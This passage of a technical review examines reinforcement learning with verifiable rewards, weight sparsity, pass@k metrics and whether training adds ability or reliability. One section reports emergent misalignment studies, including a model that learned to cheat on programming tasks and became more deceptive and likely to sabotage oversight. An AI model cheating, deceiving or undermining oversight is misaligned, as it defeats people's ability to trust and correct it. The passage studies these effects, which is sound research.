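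After the first four updates, 98.84% of the BF16 weights were unchanged, compared with 90.79% in otherwise similar training with FP16, a more finely spaced 16-bit format. FP16 showed about eight times as many changed weights. Rounding affects the model's responses as well as the measurement, because the model generates its responses with the rounded weights. A change that exists only in the 32-bit copy can't affect the responses yet.

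*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sparsity measurements with a test suited to BF16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. At a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The contrast between the two kinds of training remains, but the claim that reinforcement learning needs only a small part of the network is weaker than it first seemed.

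Where the weights change is more relevant to whether the learning is prompt-specific. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights both had changed divided by the number either had changed. In one block of the network, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance when they changed the training data. Training on one dataset changed 14.6% of the weights, and 67.1% of those also changed in training on the other dataset, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

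If the starting model largely determines which weights training changes, it is less surprising that many different problems produce similar gains. But the overlap between runs is weak evidence for a shared disposition, because it is far from complete and may include weights that two runs moved in opposite directions. None of these comparisons used a model trained on a single problem.

The changes may not need to be in their usual place either. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR mostly avoids changing the weights that contribute most to the largest components of each matrix, and that training only those weights was less effective. TinyLoRA acts entirely through the largest components, yet it recovers most of the gain in the instruction-tuned model. These results don't contradict each other, because the two methods restrict training in different ways. They suggest that quite different parameter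 changes can produce a similar change in behaviour.

### Would supervised training do the same?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a given response more likely, word by word, whereas reinforcement learning compares responses the model has written itself. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters and scored 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

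They hypothesize that this happens because the methods differ in how much the model has to absorb. Four rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1 provide at most four bits of information about what to reinforce. A written solution contains far more, including wording unrelated to whether the answer is right, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of it. In the toy policy, much of this wording would go into the prompt-specific part. The baseline is also uncertain, and if the untrained model really scored 88.2%, supervised training with so few parameters made it worse.

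The source of the training text may matter more than the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 91.2% of its parameters unchanged after supervised training on its own correct solutions. Preference training, which they classify as reinforcement learning, left fewer than 8% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. A model needs to change less to become more likely to write what it already tends to write. RLVR always trains on the model's own responses, so it favours shifts among existing behaviours even when the reward is spurious.

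In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared supervised training with GRPO in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the main model in the one-problem experiments. They trained it on a large set of mathematics problems and, every 100 steps, identified the attention heads that contributed most to its reasoning. Supervised training added many heads to this group, and most of them stayed. GRPO added only a few, which came and went as the reward rose and fell.

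They describe GRPO as a search among existing pathways, which would fit a shift in disposition. However, their method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a head near the cut-off can enter or leave the group without its role changing much. The interventions are also hard to interpret because, for one group of heads, increasing activity by 30% raised the mathematics score from 56 to 60, while halving activity raised it to 63.

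A single problem can also be enough for a form of supervised training. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) has stronger models critique many candidate answers to one problem, then trains a model to produce those critiques. This worked much better than ordinary supervised training on one problem, and it matched or exceeded reinforcement learning with much less computation. Accuracy on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023 could rise by more than 20 points.

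Generalisation from one problem is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning. Both successful methods expose the model to many different attempts at the problem, while ordinary supervised training repeats a few solutions. This variety may prevent the model from memorising one text. But the critiques also contain knowledge from stronger models, which RLVR doesn't provide, so the two methods may work for different reasons.

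### When a broad shift is unwelcome

A habit that spreads from a narrow task to other prompts can also be harmful. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could produce the same effect.

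They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version of it that had received no safety training. The training prompts covered coding, health, law and car maintenance. For each area, one grader rewarded inaccurate responses and another rewarded accurate ones. The graders were language models with written instructions.

The team then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Long training also made the models incoherent, so the team used the latest checkpoint at which less than 5% of responses were incoherent.

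Rewarding inaccurate responses produced significant misalignment in many of the areas, and this misalignment increased during training. The effect was substantially stronger in the helpful-only model. Some models also referred to another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for accurate advice did this much less often. The study describes such broad misconduct as easy to specify, since a reward of one number per response was enough to elicit it.

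The OpenAI team studied what had changed inside a model using GPT-4o and supervised training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential one responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and training on bad advice strengthens those likely to give it. On this account, the model then also shows those characters' other behaviour.

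The same study gives unusually direct evidence that broad and narrow changes are separate. The team took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again for 35 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, and fine-tuning on secure code reduced it to 0.1%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

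If strategy A stands for the bad behaviour, the toy policy does the same. Suppose training on one prompt has raised $s$ and $u_x$ to 2, and later training on other prompts brings $s$ back to 0. The policy then returns to using A half the time on unseen prompts, but still uses A 88.1% of the time on the original prompt.

Other studies, some done at the same time, support the idea of a shared direction, but they used supervised training. The OpenAI team describe work by Turner and colleagues, who found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and could produce it with the simplest possible change to a single weight matrix. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that separately trained models develop nearly the same internal direction, and Arturi and colleagues found that different narrow tasks change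 overlapping sets of directions in the parameters. These studies confirm that narrow training can lead to broader misconduct, but they don't independently confirm the result for reinforcement learning.

### Why do wrong rewards help in one case and harm in the other?

Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and saw mathematics scores rise by 24.1 points, while OpenAI rewarded wrong answers and saw misconduct spread. No experiment has compared the two settings directly, but the gradient of the toy policy suggests an explanation. Training strengthens a habit in proportion to

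$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}),$$

where $p$ is how often the model shows the habit and the bracket is the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. The effect of a wrong reward therefore depends on which habits help to earn it.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a response earned a reward only if it matched one particular wrong answer. Finishing a solution and following a standard method make a match more likely, so training strengthens both. Malicious advice doesn't help a model reach the answer 7 instead of 5, so training shouldn't strengthen it. The OpenAI graders, by contrast, rewarded any inaccurate response. A character who habitually gives bad advice would earn that reward on most prompts, so training would strengthen that character.

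The rewards being compared also have to be similar. OpenAI's grader is closer to an inverted reward, which quickly ruined performance in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Even an incorrect label can be harmful compared with the right control. Wang and colleagues found that the label 4 led to a lower score than no reward.

The factor $p(1-p)$ may explain why safety training made a difference. It is 90 times as large when a model shows a bad habit in 10% of its responses as when it shows the habit in 0.1%. A model without safety training probably produces more bad responses for reinforcement learning to reward. In supervised training, the examples already contain the bad behaviour, and the OpenAI team found no meaningful difference between GPT-4o with and without safety training. They too suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in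 supervised training.

The OpenAI team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to mathematics questions, and this too led to misconduct in other areas, so the subject of the training data is not a sufficient explanation. GPT-4o wrote those answers after being told to get them wrong, whereas the incorrect labels in Shao and colleagues' study were the usual mistakes of the model being trained. Deliberate errors may be better evidence of a bad character than ordinary ones.

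If so, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour should limit how far that behaviour spreads, because the request can explain the behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2026), cited in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), report that deliberately eliciting a trait during training can make it less common afterwards.

Shao and colleagues measured how well their models solved problems, so spurious rewards in mathematics could still have changed the models' conduct without anyone noticing. One set of questions might not be enough to detect such a change. The OpenAI team studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the team's main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

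## Does the training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Training can change a model's general disposition without adding any ability. The two-strategy policy, for example, became more accurate on unseen problems although neither strategy had improved. A model could also gain a new ability that helps with only one type of puzzle. The range of problems a change affects therefore doesn't show whether the training added ability.

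Researchers usually test whether training adds ability by giving the model many attempts at a problem before reinforcement learning. If it solves the problem once in 200 tries, training that makes it succeed every time has only made it more reliable.

### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all the problems in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice, researchers draw $N$ responses per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

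$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which is one minus the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one.

The two-strategy policy shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose each strategy always solves certain problems and never solves the others. Out of 100 problems, A solves 60 and B solves 30, including 10 that A can't solve, so together they solve 70. Training makes the policy choose A more often.

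| Use of A | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (before training) | 45.0 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 90% | 57.0 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 99.9% | 60.0 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

When the policy chooses strategy A 90% of the time, it scores 12 points higher on single attempts than before training, and no lower with 64 or more attempts. At 99.9%, it scores 15 points higher on single attempts but almost 8 points lower with 256, because it so rarely tries B on the ten problems that need it. It can still carry out both strategies as well as before.

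Pass@k mainly depends on how many problems have a per-attempt success probability well above $1/k$. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets, much as what training can reach depends on the training budget.

### The case that training only narrows the search

*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning improved one model's first answers more than the best of its many attempts. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued more generally in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find before this training. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS.

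The team compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, with versions that others had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They gave each pair the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models were better at small $k$ on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the base models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved.

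Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 reduced this drop slightly, and raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's reversed only part of it.

Repairing the answer format would produce the same pattern at small $k$. A model that boxes only 60% of its answers loses many points when it gets one attempt, but after 256 attempts it will almost certainly have boxed a correct answer to any problem it often solves. Large $k$ removes much of the disadvantage that poor formatting gives base models in ordinary tests. But format repair can't explain why the trained models fall behind at large $k$, so they must have become less likely to solve some problems.

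DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, had a much higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR does not. Their most direct evidence that the base model could already produce the RLVR-trained models' solutions comes from only two AIME problems, for which they measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions.

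### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts can also get the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If base models guess more often than trained ones, pass@k overstates what base models can do.

Yue and colleagues checked this by hand, reading the successful responses to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

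Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which let them check far more responses. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it, and the trained model scored higher at every $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had also tested a DAPO-trained 32-billion-parameter model, but they counted only the answer and found that the base model overtook it.

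The judge may partly explain this reversal. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that can solve a problem could still fail by skipping steps. They confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. With large groups and a reward whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

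$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound rollouts get an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36. An unsound rollout with a correct answer still gets +1.69, but most unsound rollouts fail, so on average training discourages them.

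The theorem explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent but doesn't explain how it first appears. If $p_c$ is zero, the group has no sound rollout to reinforce. With a random reward, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so both averages are zero.

### Diversity collapse and overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@k falls at large $k$, but blame how researchers allocate the training. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

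$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The rate at which pass@256 rises with the model's success rate $p$ on a problem is 256 at $p = 0$ and practically zero at $p = 1/8$. So if one of eight rollouts is correct and the true success rate is near 1/8, further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. The training can still make the model favour a few familiar solutions, which may reduce its chances of solving other problems.

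Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the average score on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, in percent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| 5 passes through the data | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| 20 passes | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The last 15 passes of training barely raised the score on single attempts and lowered the score at 256 attempts by 4.6 points. The same run could therefore look successful or harmful depending on $k$ and when the team stopped it.

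An average score can fall even when a model starts solving some new problems, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked 976 held-out problems individually. The untrained model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of those, but it did solve 38 of the 265 that the untrained model had missed.

Many of these changes could be chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one set of 256 attempts and fail in the next. If its success rate hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to fall in either set, but five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Just 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. These two counts would be about equal if training had changed nothing, so the loss is real,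 but the evidence for newly solvable problems in this run is weak. The team read the gains more favourably, partly because some problems stayed solvable across successive checkpoints.

Their intervention gives the idea better support. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so these groups would have produced no learning signal. This method instead gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the mean. Training therefore makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifts probability to other responses, some of which may be correct. The rise could reflect new solutions or just a more varied search among solutions the base model could already produce.

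The team's full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 by 8.6 to 12.7 points on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math and kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a gain of three problems, and the team trained each method only once. The results suggest that a model can become more reliable without narrowing its search, but they are weaker evidence on whether it can solve anything new.

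### When small gains multiply

A long solution fails if any of its steps fails, so modest improvements in each step can greatly improve the whole. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, illustrate this with a five-step problem. If the model completes each step with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

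If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of getting all five steps right becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, about 69 times as high as before. The model already had every component skill, but it now sometimes solves a problem that it almost always failed.

They tested the idea on four artificial rule systems. One combines A,C,Z with B,B,C to give B,D,B by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. They trained Qwen3, Llama 3 and Google's open Gemma 3 models with GRPO for 100 steps. The 12,800 training problems each had one operation, and the 800 test problems each had two to five.

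Of the test problems that the untrained models never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on those was about 60%. The probability of getting every step right correlated with success on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some of the gain may come from learning the notation or answer format, since the average training reward started near zero. Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single operations they had mastered.

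Wang, Li and colleagues count these successes as new capability, but their own five-step calculation doesn't quite show that. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues would count the successes as an increase in reliability.

The disagreement matters less for longer problems, because making each step more reliable amounts to a new ability to solve the whole problem in any practical number of attempts. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 0.000006 to 0.028. In 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would have less than a 1% chance of solving the problem even once, while the trained model would almost certainly solve it at least once.

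### Does longer training find new solutions?

Ordinary GRPO can reinforce a success only after one occurs. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes it needs in a small artificial world. They trained language models from scratch on 9 million games in which a player must get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed and only another tool, a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, the better choice is to switch to the hammer.

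The team controlled how often this switch appeared in the original training data, then ran GRPO with 102,400 attempts per run. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

They could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch,

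$$E = \sum_{g}\big[1-(1-q_g)^{N}\big],$$

where $q_g$ is the untrained model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at the problem in group $g$, and $N$ is the group size. Each term has the form of pass@k with $k = N$. Runs had even odds of learning the switch when $E$ was about 35, and roughly nine in ten learned it when $E$ was 80.

The apparent limit was partly due to the number of attempts allowed. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before, almost exactly as predicted. Of 210 runs with the original number of attempts, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested and 53 for all nine. A run could learn to switch even for a rule on which it had never tried the alternative tool.

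The threshold of 35 is specific to this world and training method, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. Still, as a rough guide, it shows why composition could matter. At a success rate of 0.0024, groups of eight would produce 35 successes in about 1,800 groups, or 14 training steps of 128 groups each. The ten-step problem would need around 5,800 training steps. Training on the single operations could improve performance on it much sooner, because the model earns rewards on those operations from the start.

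Direct evidence from longer training of ordinary language models is mixed. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new reasoning patterns after RLVR but also a loss in pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and ended before real exploration began. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a persistent advantage on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. These results seem to conflict with the decline over 20 passes through MATH, but repeating the same 7,500 problems may have a different effect from training for longer on a wider range of tasks.

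### What one problem and random rewards can tell us

The random-reward and one-problem runs show that drawing out existing ability is enough to produce large gains in some models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues likewise interpret such gains partly as better instruction following and clearer presentation of answers.

Even if training on a few prompts or with spurious rewards only elicits existing ability, correct rewards on many problems may add new ability. MATH-500 can hardly settle this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that the model already solves 96.2% of the test's problems within 256 attempts before reinforcement learning, so almost any gain in its score must come from greater reliability, whichever reward is used. A method that taught the model new mathematics might score no higher on this test than one that only taught it to finish its answers.

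Correct rewards seem to have a different effect. They had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, and later in training the model used code less as its answers in words improved. But both observations are based on single attempts, so they could reflect more reliable use of existing skills. Zhu and Kang's wrong-label experiments measured pass@k, and their results suggest that a spurious reward can raise pass@1 while narrowing the range of solutions the model finds over repeated attempts.

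Larger runs could still give different results. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has limited most studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest tests of the claim described here are the comparisons of DAPO-trained 32-billion-parameter models, and their results depend on whether a correct answer with unsound reasoning counts as a success. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to extend their work to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough for them to train it.
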